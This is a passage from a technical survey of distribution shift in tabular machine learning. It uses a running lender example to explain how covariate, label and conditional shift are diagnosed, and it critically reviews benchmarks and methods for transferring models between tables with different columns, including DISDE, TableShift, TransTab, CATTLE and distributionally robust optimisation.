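The accident row omits California as a source, because the documentation lists 31 affected pairs for it but only 13 targets.

In the three census tasks, a change in P(y|x) was the main cause of the performance loss in 255 of 283 pairs of places (90%). This is strong evidence about moving census models between US states, but weaker evidence about tables in general, because the 283 pairs come from only 12 combinations of task and source state, and the same targets recur in all of them. For example, if the relationship between the features and income is different in Puerto Rico than on the mainland, that one difference can account for several of the pairs.

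In the other rows, conditional shift was dominant in only about half of the accident pairs and in none of the comparisons over time. The accident data has 47 columns and the income data has nine, which fits the idea that missing columns cause much of the conditional shift, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

Demographic differences seem to matter less than geographic ones. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group in each of five common datasets and tested them on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. The models did nearly as well as the best ones for the smallest group. Many transfers between states also lost little accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than five points in 283 of the 600 census pairs, and the Californian income model lost more than five points in only 14 of 50 places.

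### Finding where the relation changed

Once the second part of the decomposition is large, the analyst can ask which rows it comes from. Liu and colleagues propose a method with four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier and calculate DISDE's weights.
2. Fit one model to the source rows and another to the target rows, using these weights so that both concentrate on the inputs the tables share.
3. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the size of the difference between the two models' predictions.
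4. Select the branches of the tree where the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

In the lender example, the difference is eight points for stable applicants and zero for the rest, so the tree selects the stable group. This gives a simple description that a person can investigate. For California and Puerto Rico, the method selected college-educated women in roughly full-time work, aged at least 31 when the two models were XGBoost and at least 39 when they were neural networks. The XGBoost region also included only certain occupations, such as management, finance, law and education. This description led the researchers to add the column for English proficiency.

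They also used the region to decide which labels to collect. They took 250 labelled rows from Puerto Rico, either at random from the whole population or from the region, added them to the Californian training data, and retrained five kinds of model. Rows from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than random rows did.

The lender example shows why this can work. A random sample of 250 of B's finished loans would include about 75 to stable applicants, so the standard error of their estimated default rate would be 4.3 points. If all 250 sampled loans were to stable applicants, the standard error would be 2.4 points. Labels from unstable applicants would add little, because A's estimate of 40% is already correct for them.

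However, the method needs labelled target rows to find the region. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 rows from Puerto Rico, and an analyst with that many labels could train on them instead. Targeted collection saves labels only if a much smaller first batch is enough to find the region, which Liu and colleagues did not test. With few labels, the tree may select a group whose outcomes differ by chance, so the analyst should check the difference on new rows from the region before collecting hundreds more.

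### Class shares and the shift gap

Gardner and colleagues reached an apparently different conclusion with TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, health and public policy. They found that a model's shift gap was closely related to the change in P(y) but not to their measures of change in P(x) or P(y|x).

Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 34.5 points for the tuned boosted trees, with a median fall of 5.1. The table shows seven of the tasks. The change in P(y) is the difference in the share of positive outcomes, calculated from the published squared differences.

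| Task | Source and target differ in | Change in P(y), points | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a tutoring system | School | 26 | 34.5 |
| Repayment of home-equity loans | Estimated risk | 31 | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 41 | 14.5 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of institution | 18 | 11.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 4 | 6.3 |
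| Diabetes | Race | 18 | 4.5 |
| Income | Region | 8 | 1.3 |

These gaps don't represent typical transfers, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a significant gap and, where there was no obvious way to divide a dataset, held out the group on which the trees lost the most accuracy.

Across all datasets and models, the correlation between the gap and the squared change in P(y) was about 0.7. This correlation depends heavily on the first four tasks in the table. Using only the boosted trees' results, it is 0.64 over all 15 tasks and 0.14 over the other 11. Even among the first four, the insurance task had the largest change in P(y) but lost less than half as much accuracy as the tutoring task. These figures also make it hard to accept another of the paper's results, that source accuracy and the change in P(y) together explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

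The missing relationship with conditional shift is easier to explain, because the measure used cannot detect a change in P(y|x). Gardner and colleagues passed the inputs from each table through a neural network trained on the source and compared the network's internal activations. These depend only on x, so the measure uses no target outcomes. It would be zero for the conditional-shift version of lender B that has A's mix of applicants. It also had a correlation of 0.99 with the measure of covariate shift, though this is largely because the two intensive-care tasks have values in the tens of billions on both measures.

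### Whether the two benchmarks disagree

A change in P(y) can accompany any of the three shifts, so TableShift's result does not contradict WhyShift's. For example, in each of the original three versions of lender B, the default rate rises from 18.3% to 30.7%, so the error of a model that always predicts repayment also rises by 12.4 points. DISDE divides this increase in error as follows.

| Lender B | Inputs, first part | P(y given x) | Inputs, third part | Total |
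|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Label shift | 0.8 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 12.4 |
| Conditional shift | 0 | 12.4 | 0 | 12.4 |

TableShift's measure of label shift is 0.124² = 0.015 in every row. If a model always predicts the common class, its shift gap follows the change in P(y) exactly, even if every shift is conditional. Most real models distinguish between the classes better than this, but any model that mainly predicts the common class will make more errors when the other class becomes more frequent. The gap will therefore probably correlate somewhat with the change in P(y), whatever the cause.

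For the home-equity task, Gardner and colleagues split the loans into source and target at a score of 63 on a third party's estimate of risk. This changes P(x) by design, and it also changes P(y) because the score helps to predict repayment. The change in P(y) is one of the largest in the benchmark, but a correction for label shift would be hard to justify. If the score were among the columns, DISDE could not separate the effects of the different shifts either, because no source loan would have the same inputs as a target loan.

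DISDE has the opposite weakness, because it has no term for label shift. In the table, it attributes 10.5 of the 12.4 points lost to pure label shift to P(y|x). This is correct by definition, since label shift changes P(y|x), but it hides a practical difference, which is that label shift can be corrected with only unlabelled target rows. Some of WhyShift's 255 pairs could be close to label shift, but the counts don't show how many.

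Cai and colleagues point out that DISDE can diagnose label shift if x is replaced with y. This version measures how much of the extra loss comes from the change in class shares, with the loss within each class held fixed, but it doesn't test whether P(x|y) stayed the same. The model that always predicts repayment is wrong about every defaulter and right about every repayer, so this version would attribute all 12.4 points to the class shares in all three rows.

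*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), a study of a tabular foundation model, applies both DISDE and TableShift's measure of the change in P(y). Using both is better than using either alone, but they still cannot distinguish label shift from a conditional shift that changes the default rate. Distinguishing the two shifts requires testing whether P(x|y) is the same in both tables.

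### Whether a better source model is a better target model

If lender B has no outcome data and must choose among several models, it might take the one that is most accurate at lender A. This is reasonable if source and target accuracy rise together. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the two usually rose together for image models, across many architectures, training-set sizes and settings. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for images of tissue.

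Results from the two tabular benchmarks seem to conflict on whether a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between the two over 15 tasks and 19 types of model. Liu and colleagues fitted a line for each of their seven pairs of datasets, using 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and measured the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explained (R²). R² was 0.75 for the insurance data from 2010 and 2017 and 0.84 for the artificial age shift, the two pairs where the inputs caused most of the loss. It was between 0.04 and 0.51 for the five pairs with mostly conditional shift.

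Much of the disagreement arises because the correlations compare different things. The figure of 0.81 pools all the tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others in both tables. It does not show that the model that does better on a task's source data will also do better on its target data. In the tutoring task, CatBoost was 94.3% accurate at the source schools and 58.4% accurate at the target schools. A neural network trained for robustness scored 93.2% and 58.3%, so CatBoost's advantage shrank from 1.1 points to 0.1. The separate lines that Liu and colleagues fitted are more relevant to lender B's choice.

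Those lines support the view that conditional shift weakens the relationship, but seven pairs are too few to show by how much. The taxi data, where conditional shift caused the entire loss, had an R² of 0.51, while the accident data, where it caused 60%, had the lowest R², 0.04. Including thousands of settings can also raise R², because models that are badly tuned for both tables make the relationship look stronger.

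The broker column described earlier shows how conditional shift can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that uses the column estimates risk better at A than one that ignores it, but worse at B, where applying through a broker has the opposite effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a related reversal in images when models fitted noisy training labels exactly and could also use a misleading feature, such as the colour of a digit. When the researchers stopped training early, source and target accuracy rose together again. Loan outcomes are also noisy, which is another reason to avoid models that memorise the source table.

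When target labels are available, they are a better basis than source data for choosing a model's settings. On the transfer from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that tree models did substantially better when their settings were chosen using target data. Three ways of choosing settings from source data, including two based on performance within subgroups, gave less accurate results that were similar to each other.

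### Splitting tables by time

WhyShift and TableShift mostly compare different places or groups. In industry, a model is more often trained on past rows and applied to future ones. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with TabReD, a benchmark by Rubachev and colleagues that tests models on later rows than the training rows. The argument for this design is that all tabular data is inherently temporal, and that industrial tables usually have timestamps and many columns.

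A random split hides changes over time because it puts loans from the same month in both the training and test data. If borrowers' behaviour changes every year, the model will look more reliable on the test data than it will be on next year's loans.

There is less evidence about which kind of shift is most common over time. In WhyShift, performance fell by more than five points in four comparisons between years. Changes in the inputs caused most of the loss in each, but all four used the same insurance task, in New York and California. In the Brazilian credit data, by contrast, changes in P(y) and P(y|x) became more important when the pandemic began. A gradual change in who applies and a sudden change in the economy may therefore produce different kinds of shift, even in the same table.

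Lender A can use its own loans to separate the effect of time from the effect of moving a model to another lender. Suppose A trains a model on loans from before 2024, and its error is three points higher on A's 2025 loans than on held-out loans from the training period. If the error on lender B's 2025 loans is ten points higher than on those held-out loans, about seven of those points come from differences between the lenders. B may be able to reduce the other three by asking A for a model trained on more recent loans.

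## Transferring a model between tables with different columns

A trained model requires a value for every column in its training table. If lender A's model uses applicants' debts and lender B does not record them, an analyst has to remove the column, fill it in or build a model that accepts different sets of columns.

### Keeping only the shared columns

The simplest method is to retrain A's model using only the columns that both tables have. This requires A's labelled rows and a list of B's columns, and it produces a model of the outcome given the shared columns, s. The model's estimates are right for B if P(y|s) is the same in both tables. If it is not, the analyst can apply one of the earlier corrections to the shared columns, provided its assumptions hold for them.

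Deleting a useful column costs accuracy even when nothing has shifted. The earlier debt example separates this cost from the cost of the shift. Stable applicants default at 5% with low debt and 25% with high debt, and 60% of B's have high debt, but A's model without the debt column predicts 9% for all of them. Its mean squared error against their true risks at B is

0.4 × (0.09 − 0.05)² + 0.6 × (0.09 − 0.25)² = 0.0160

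The average risk in this group at B is 17%, so (0.17 − 0.09)² = 0.0064 of the error comes from the shift, and recalibrating on outcomes from B can remove it. The other 0.0096 remains even if the model predicts 17% for everyone, because it can't distinguish applicants with low and high debts without the debt column. If B refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, it would refuse the 60% with high debt when using a model with the column, but would accept the whole group when using a model without it, even after perfect recalibration.

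Deletion also discards the columns that only B records. If B records applicants' debts and A does not, an analyst can train A's model on the shared columns and add its prediction to B's table as a new column. A small model trained on B's finished loans then combines this prediction with the debts. This is a form of stacking, in which one model's output becomes another's input. The first model estimates the risk for each job status from A's loans, so the second mainly has to estimate the effect of debt from B's outcomes.

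### Filling in a column from the source

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. When B lacks the debt column, an analyst can train a model on A's rows to predict debt from the shared columns, apply it to B's applicants, and pass the completed rows to A's original model. This needs no outcomes from B.

The result depends on the estimate. The table below assumes that 60% of A's unstable applicants have high debt, so 32% of all A's applicants do. It also assumes predicted risk rises in proportion to the probability of high debt. The true average risk for B's stable applicants is 17%.

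| Estimate used for B's missing debts | Probability of high debt, stable applicants | Predicted risk, stable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value at A | 0% | 5% |
| Average over all of A's applicants | 32% | 11.4% |
| Average over A's stable applicants | 20% | 9% |
| Average over B's stable applicants | 60% | 17% |

Estimating debts from A's stable applicants gives 9%, the same as deleting the column, because averaging A's risks over A's debts gives A's overall risk at each s. By the earlier formula for a missing column u, the right average for B uses B's debts. Filling in debts from A therefore assumes that P(u|s) is the same in both tables, so that applicants with the same job status have similar debts at both lenders. If that were true, deleting the column would not have caused a shift. To get from 9% to 17%, the analyst needs some debt data from B, such as the survey of 100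 applicants described earlier.

The cruder estimates can be wrong even when the populations match. Using the most common value treats every stable applicant as having low debt, and the resulting prediction of 5% is too low even for A's own applicants. Using the average can also produce a wrong prediction when the model is a decision tree. A tree that splits the debt column at 0.5 sends an average of 0.32 down the low-debt branch and predicts 5%.

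With unlimited data, filling in a missing column using the source cannot work better than deleting it, because the filled-in values are computed from the shared columns and add no information about the applicant. Filling it in can help when outcomes are scarce. For example, the source may have 100,000 applications but only 1,000 finished loans. If debt depends on fifty shared columns in a complicated way, and those columns affect default only through debt, the analyst can use all the applications to learn to predict debt from the shared columns, then use the finished loans to estimate how debt affects default.

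A 2024 method by Chang and colleagues for linear regression fills in the target's missing columns using a relation learned from the source. According to *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression*, the method requires this relation to be similar in both tables, which is hard to verify and often false in practice. If B has never recorded debts, its table can't be used to check this.

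### Filling in a column from the target

The source can also be the table that lacks a column. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Deep Tabular Models*, propose a method for this case that they call pseudo-features. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the source outcomes without the column.
2. Fine-tune the network on the target rows to predict the missing column.
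3. Use it to fill in the column for every source row.
4. Retrain on the completed source table, then fine-tune on the target outcomes using the column's real values.

When the target lacks the column, the network instead learns to predict it from the source and fills in the target rows.

The fine-tuning in step 4 is essential because filled-in values cannot show how the column affects the outcome. Suppose B records debts, A does not, and an analyst randomly assigns high debt to 60% of A's stable applicants. The assignment ignores who defaulted, so applicants with "high" and "low" debt both default at 9%, and a model trained on A's completed table estimates no effect of debt. Only B's outcomes can correct this estimate. With 100 finished loans to stable applicants at B, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 6.6 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 20 percentage points.

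Levin and colleagues tested the method on the hospital records of 34,925 patients, with 172 columns and 12 diagnoses. They trained networks to predict 11 of the diagnoses using about 22,700 patients, and then to predict the twelfth using between 4 and 200 patients. They removed an important column from one of these two tables and compared networks trained without the column, with its filled-in values and with its real values.

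Models did better with the filled-in column than without it, but generally worse than with the real values. When the source lacked the column and the target had 10 to 100 labelled patients, the filled-in column worked about as well as the real one. The method helped less when the target lacked the column, and Levin and colleagues suggest that real values matter more in the target than in the source. Removing three columns at once gave similar results.

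These comparisons are reported only as average ranks, so the size of the gain is unknown. In a case where both tables had the same columns, pretraining a network raised its ROC-AUC for diabetes from 0.51 to 0.66 with four labelled patients, and from 0.80 to 0.82 with 200.

The source and target patients also came from the same group, so P(u|s) was the same in both tables apart from sampling error. The experiment shows that pseudo-features can help when this assumption holds, but it doesn't test transfer between two hospitals whose patients differ.

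### Linear regression with incomplete sources

Heterogeneous importance weighting, the regression method in *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression*, combines a target table that has every column with several source tables that each lack some columns.

Filling in the columns missing from the source tables isn't enough. Suppose the loss on a loan has a coefficient of −3 for income and 1 for debt at both lenders, A and B, with each column measured from its average. Debt rises by 0.5 for each unit of income at A and by 1.5 at B, but A's table has no debt column. In that table, the loss falls by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for each unit of income. If an analyst fills in A's debts using the relation at B, the true coefficients imply a fall of only 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A regression on the completed rows will change these correct coefficients to account for the difference.

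The method reduces the influence of such rows in five steps:

1. Estimate the target coefficients from the target rows alone.
2. Fill in each source's missing columns as linear combinations of its recorded ones, using correlations measured in whichever tables have both columns.
3. Give each source row an artificial outcome, computed from its completed columns, the estimated target coefficients and random noise. Train a classifier to distinguish artificial outcomes from real ones, and use its odds as weights.
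4. Discard source rows with outcomes far from the target model's prediction, or for which the source and target models disagree too much.
5. Fit a weighted regression to the target rows and the remaining source rows.

The weight on a source row is

density of its outcome under the target coefficients / density of its outcome in the source

with both densities taken at the same recorded inputs. Unlike the usual importance weight, which compares inputs, this one compares outcomes at the same inputs, so a source loan counts for more if its loss would be relatively more likely at the target.

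With exact weights, the weighted regression would recover the target coefficients for many ways of filling in the columns. But exact weights require the true target coefficients, which step 1 can only estimate from a small table. The bound on each coefficient's squared error reflects this limit. It is of order (1 + g)/N, where N is roughly the total number of target rows and usable source rows, and g is a penalty for the differences between the tables. If the sources are very different, g cancels the benefit of the extra rows, and the bound is about the same as for the target table alone.

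An adaptive version rescales the filled-in columns to fit the source outcomes better. In simulations with 5 columns, 20 target rows and ten sources of 70 rows each, both versions had lower errors than least squares fitted to the target rows alone. They estimated the coefficient of a column recorded in all 720 rows more precisely than the coefficient of a column recorded in only 90. With 300 columns and 150 target rows, they outperformed a Lasso fitted to the target rows alone in most settings.

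The test on real data was to predict the activity of one gene from 153 others in two brain tissues, using 11 other tissues as sources, with about 170 samples per tissue. Both versions of the method predicted better than a Lasso trained only on target data, even after another 30% of each source's columns were removed. With those columns removed, the adaptive version kept fewer source rows.

These experiments changed the columns and the distribution together, as a transfer between two lenders would. The main comparisons are with models trained only on the target table, so they show that the source tables helped, but not whether filling in those tables' columns worked better than transferring a model of the shared columns.

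### Reusing column embeddings

Many neural networks for tables represent each column by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns. For a numerical column such as income, the network multiplies the embedding by the value. For a categorical column such as job status, it looks up a separate embedding for each category. Later layers combine the embeddings into a prediction. If two tables share a column, the target network can reuse the source network's embedding for it and learn new ones only for the other columns.

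Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Transferability of Tokens in Deep Models for Tabular Data*, found that ordinary training leaves the embeddings almost random, because the later layers can make accurate predictions from them anyway. Their method, TabToken, averages the embeddings in each row to get a vector T and adds a penalty to the training loss:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖Tᵢ − S(yᵢ)‖²

Here S(yᵢ) is the mean of T over the rows with the same outcome as row i. The penalty tends to give similar embeddings to categories with similar outcomes, such as "manager" and "entrepreneur" in a credit-risk table.

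On the target, TabToken keeps the embeddings of shared columns fixed. It initializes the embeddings of each new column to the average of all source embeddings, then trains them and the later layers on target outcomes. With enough target labels, the network can adapt to a conditional shift, but the fixed embeddings are still a disadvantage if categories that behaved alike in the source behave differently in the target.

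Zhou and colleagues split each of ten datasets into a source and a target that shared about half of the target's columns. The classification targets had five labelled rows per class, and the regression targets had five in total. TabToken beat all eight other methods on nine of the ten tasks, but on the classification tasks it won, it led the next best method by only 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Over all seven classification tasks, its accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher than that of a similar network trained on the target labels alone.

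A comparison with an older method, OPID, suggests that the reused embeddings may matter less than these results imply. OPID trains a classifier on the shared columns and passes its output to the target model as a new column, much like the stacking described above. It beat TabToken on two of seven tasks and was within 1.4 points on the others, but OPID requires the analyst to know in advance which columns the tables will share.

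Zhou and colleagues also tested a modified TabToken that reused embeddings from an unrelated table with no shared columns. On a dataset of eye movements, it was 39.8% accurate, the same as the original version, which reused the embeddings of eight shared columns. A network trained on the target alone was 39.2% accurate. For this dataset at least, the small gain does not seem to depend on what the model learned about the shared columns from the source table.

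The source and target rows in the main experiment came from the same distribution. A separate test kept the columns the same and added noise to the source, with a standard deviation equal to 10% of each column's standard deviation. TabToken's accuracy changed by 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.9 and 4.8 for two other methods. But noise of this size reduces the best linear slope by only about 1%, so the test doesn't show how well TabToken would work after a large change in applicants or their risks.

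### Networks that use column names

An embedding tied to one column can't be used for a column that the source table lacked. *TransTab* (Wang and Sun, 2022) builds the embedding from the column's name instead. Its network turns a categorical cell into text, such as "gender is man", and learns an embedding for each word or part of a word. For a number, it multiplies the embedding of the column name by the value. It includes a yes-or-no column only when the value is yes. The network accepts any number of columns and can learn that "previously smoked" and "smoking history" mean the same thing.

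This allows a source model to make predictions on a table with new columns before any target outcomes are available, which TabToken cannot do. The predictions are correct only if the names mean the same thing in both tables and the quantities they describe have the same relation to the outcome. In the earlier example, one lender recorded contractors as "stable" and the other as "unstable", but a network that uses the words would treat the two columns as identical. Names also cannot show how a new column affects the outcome, except through its resemblance to source columns.

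Wang and Sun tested TransTab on predicting death in five tables from cancer trials, with 15 to 49 columns and 994 to 3,871 patients. When they trained each model on a single table, TransTab had the highest ROC-AUC on all five, by margins of 0.001 to 0.019. This result involves no transfer, and one of the tables contains only about 20 deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

In another test, new columns arrived in stages. Other models had to discard either the new columns or the older rows, while TransTab could use both, and it again ranked first on all five tables. In Wang and Sun's transfer tests, TransTab had an average rank of 1.78 among 12 methods. Their pretraining method raised AUC by an average of 2.3%.

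Later methods pretrain on many more tables. CM2 used about 2,000. XTab used 52, with separate embeddings for each table and shared later layers. *Generalized Context in Cross Attention for Transfer Learning of Disjoint Tabular Data* (Akhter, Kowsar and Samad, 2026) compared both with TransTab on five small target tables. The average ranks by ROC-AUC were 4.6 for XTab, 4.7 for CM2 and 4.8 for TransTab. XGBoost, trained only on the target table, averaged 4.7. With hundreds of labelled target rows, pretraining on other tables gave these networks no clear advantage over boosted trees.

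### Transfer between tables with no shared columns

Akhter and colleagues also propose a method, CATTLE, for two tables with nothing in common, such as seismic readings and faults in printing cylinders. Covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift are not defined for such tables, because they have no common x. A finding such as "applicants with unstable jobs default more often" cannot carry over to a table without job status. At most, the source table might provide something more general, such as a useful way of combining columns.

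CATTLE transfers part of a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine the embeddings of different columns. The network multiplies each column's embedding E by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = E W_q, k = E W_k, v = E W_v

The match between one column's query and another's key determines how much of the other column's value enters the first column's new embedding. CATTLE works as follows:

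1. Train a five-layer network on the source, either to predict its labels or to reconstruct values hidden at random.
2. Copy W_k and W_v from its top layer into the two lowest layers of a new network, and keep them fixed.
3. Train the rest of the new network, including W_q, on labelled target rows.

The output is a classifier for the target. The two tables can differ in any way, because the network must learn the entire relation between inputs and outcome from the target labels. The experiments used 70% of each target table for training, or about 380 to 1,030 rows.

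On ten pairs of tables, the version of CATTLE that reconstructs hidden values had an average ROC-AUC rank of 2.9, compared with 4.7 for XGBoost. The difference was statistically significant on four pairs, and CATTLE won three of them. The ranking excludes TabPFN v2, a tabular foundation model pretrained on about 130 million synthetic tables, which beat CATTLE on eight of the ten pairs in a separate comparison.

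CATTLE's good ranking doesn't show that the source table helped. Akhter and colleagues pretrained on several different sources for one target and found that the best and worst results differed by only 0.018 in ROC-AUC. They take this as a sign that the network learns general knowledge that doesn't depend on the source. But the results would also be close if the source contributed almost nothing.

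A control experiment with "random weights" took its fixed matrices from randomly chosen layers of the pretrained network. Both versions therefore used pretraining, so comparing them cannot show whether pretraining helps. CATTLE's ROC-AUC was 0.010 higher than the control's on average, but CATTLE's scores for the same pairs differ by up to 0.021 between the paper's main results and this experiment.

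A better control would keep the same network but replace the copied matrices with untrained ones, and another would train the whole network on the target alone. If either did as well as CATTLE, the source would be unnecessary. The paper's target-only transformer scored lower than CATTLE on all ten pairs, but it differs in other ways, such as how it represents columns.

CATTLE represents column names with BERT, a pretrained language model, so some useful knowledge could come from BERT's training text rather than the source table. Akhter and colleagues tested the value of the names by replacing them with arbitrary numbers. On a table of vehicle shapes, ROC-AUC fell from about 0.93 to between 0.42 and 0.44. But logistic regression, which uses no names, scored 0.935 on the same table. The network with numbered columns did worse than chance despite having hundreds of labelled rows, so it probably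 failed to train, and the fall does not measure how much the names contribute.

On current evidence, a lender with several hundred finished loans has little reason to pretrain on an unrelated table. Boosted trees trained on the target table are simpler, and TabPFN v2 did better in most of the direct comparisons.

### Columns that disappear after training

A column can also disappear after a model is in use, for example when a sensor fails or a credit bureau stops supplying scores. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 12 datasets, four each for binary classification, multiclass classification and regression. They trained models on all the columns, then removed some columns from the test rows. They filled the removed numerical columns with their training mean and the removed categorical columns with their most common training value.

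The benchmark has four scenarios:

- Removing one column at a time.
- Removing several columns, starting with those least correlated with the outcome.
- Removing several columns, starting with those most correlated with the outcome.
- Removing random sets of columns, with up to 10,000 combinations for each number removed.

It also covers four families of models: boosted trees, neural networks for tables, a general language model (Llama 3 8B), and language models adapted to tables. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on the binary tasks, as a percentage of each model's accuracy when it has all the columns.

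| Model | 20% of columns missing | 60% missing | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.5% | 24.9% | 35.3% |
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 15.5% | 33.2% |
| TabPFN | 4.8% | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Plain neural network | 2.4% | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5% | 17.6% | 35.1% |
| TabLLM (adapted language model) | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

LightGBM lost more than twice as much accuracy as the plain neural network when 20% or 60% of the columns were missing. One possible reason is that a tree sends every row with a filled-in value down the same branch, as in the debt example, while a neural network's prediction can change gradually with the value.

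TabLLM was probably not much better than a constant prediction to begin with. In the last column of results, every feature takes its average or most common value, so all rows look the same and a model can only make one prediction for everyone. TabLLM still kept 92% of its accuracy. This suggests a less favourable explanation for the small accuracy losses that Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of potential in language models adapted to tables.

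The regression results were similar. With 40% of the columns missing, the error of the three boosted-tree models rose by 59% to 64%. The error of NODE, a neural network that imitates an ensemble of trees, rose by only 0.3%, which suggests it had made little use of those columns. An analyst should therefore compare the models' errors when columns are missing, rather than how much each model's error rises. Cheng and colleagues found that models that did well with all the columns also tended to do well with some missing.

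They also found that the loss grows roughly in proportion to the importance of the missing columns, measured by their correlation with the outcome. Lender A could therefore use its own data to estimate how much accuracy it would lose without a particular column. However, the training and test rows had the same distribution apart from the missing columns, so the estimate may be far too low for another population. In the earlier census example, including English proficiency barely improved accuracy in California but prevented most of the drop in accuracy in Puerto Rico.

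### Changing the columns and the population together

The experiments differ in whether they changed the columns, the distribution of the data or both.

| Experiment | Columns differ | Distribution differs | Labelled target rows used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-features, hospital records | Yes | No, but the diagnosis does | 4 to 200 |
| Heterogeneous importance weighting, gene activity | Yes | Yes | About 140 |
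| TabToken, main test | Yes | No | 5 per class, or 5 in total |
| TabToken, noise test | No | Slightly | 5 per class |
| CATTLE | Yes, none shared | Yes, unrelated tables | About 380 to 1,030 |
| TabFSBench | Yes | No | None |

Of these, only the gene-activity test resembles a transfer between two lenders, where the tables share some columns but cover different populations. The results for pseudo-features and TabToken may not hold when the population also changes, because the relationships between columns can then change.

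A researcher could test this by extending the census experiment with the missing education column. They would hide education in Maryland only, fill it in using West Virginia's records and measure the employment model's accuracy in Maryland again. If the formula for a missing column is reliable, accuracy should be close to the 61% the model reached without education rather than the 70% it reached with it.

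Lender A can run a similar test before offering its model to B. It can choose two of its own regions where applicants with the same job status have different debts, hide the debt column in one of them, and transfer a model from the other. Since A has the outcomes for both regions, it can check whether a more elaborate method does better than using only the shared columns.

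## Training for robustness and adapting without labels

If lender A has to finish its model before it knows who will use it, it has no applications from lender B to estimate weights or class shares from. Robust training methods prepare a model for a range of possible targets. Test-time adaptation instead leaves training unchanged and adjusts the finished model when B's unlabelled applications arrive.

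### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the source. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set U of distributions:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The uncertainty set U usually contains every distribution within some distance (the radius) of the source. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a Python library for these methods, describes U as "a set of plausible deployment distributions".

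The choice of U determines which shifts the model is prepared for. If the distributions in U differ only in their mix of inputs, DRO prepares the model for covariate shift. In the earlier income example, the true default rates were 40%, 15% and 10% for low, middle and high earners, and the model was a straight line. The line with the smallest worst-case error predicts 35%, 20% and 5%. It is off by five points in every band, so its error is 5.0 points whatever the mix of incomes. The ordinary line had an error of 4.0 points at A and 6.9 at B.

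This calculation uses the true default rates, which A does not know. Loss measured on actual outcomes also includes noise. For low earners, the squared loss is at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under any model, compared with 0.13 for middle earners and 0.09 for high earners. The worst case is a lender with only low earners. A flat line that predicts 40% for everyone therefore has the lowest possible worst-case loss, even though it is 25 points off for middle earners and 30 points off for high earners. This means DRO can concentrate on rows that no model could predict well.

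Other uncertainty sets let the inputs and outcomes change together, so they can contain all three kinds of shift. One common version, based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), caps the weight on any source row at c. The worst case is then the average loss over the fraction 1/c of rows with the highest loss. The table shows the effect on A's model of job status, trained with squared loss. The last four columns give the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated risks in percentage points, using the three original versions of lender B.

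| Largest weight | Predicted risk, stable | Predicted risk, unstable | Error at A | B, covariate shift | B, label shift | B, conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 9% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 40% | 6.8 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 31.5% | 40% | 18.8 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 34.7 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 21.2 |

A modest limit of 1.5 helps under label shift and conditional shift but hurts under covariate shift, where the original predictions were exact. The set includes all three versions of B only when the limit reaches about 2.8. At a limit of 3, the model predicts 50% for everyone. Its guarantee still holds, because its squared loss is 0.25 at every lender in the set, but a model that ignores the applications would do as well.

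### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the distance with known groups, such as A's regions, and minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. This also protects against any mixture of the groups. It can cover covariate, label or conditional shift if the shift only changes the proportions of groups already in A.

The earlier example of strong and weak local economies fits this description. At A, 80% of applicants live in strong economies, and at B only 30% do. A model that uses only job status has the higher loss in weak economies, so group DRO predicts the default rates found there, 20% for stable jobs and 50% for unstable ones. Group DRO's typical error at B is 5.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the ordinary model. At A, its error is 12.8 points, while the ordinary model has none. If B instead operated only in strong economies, where the rates are 5% and 30%, group DRO's predictions for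 B would be much worse than the ordinary model's. Group DRO also does not protect against a kind of economy that A has never lent in.

### Invariant prediction and causal columns

Invariant prediction looks for columns whose relation to the outcome is the same in every source group, and hopes that it will also be the same in the target. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, extends this to learned representations. It seeks a representation φ and a final classifier w that solve

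min Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w is the best classifier on φ for every group e

and R_e is the average loss in group e. Because this is hard to solve exactly, the practical version adds a penalty that is zero when no group could reduce its own loss by rescaling the model's output.

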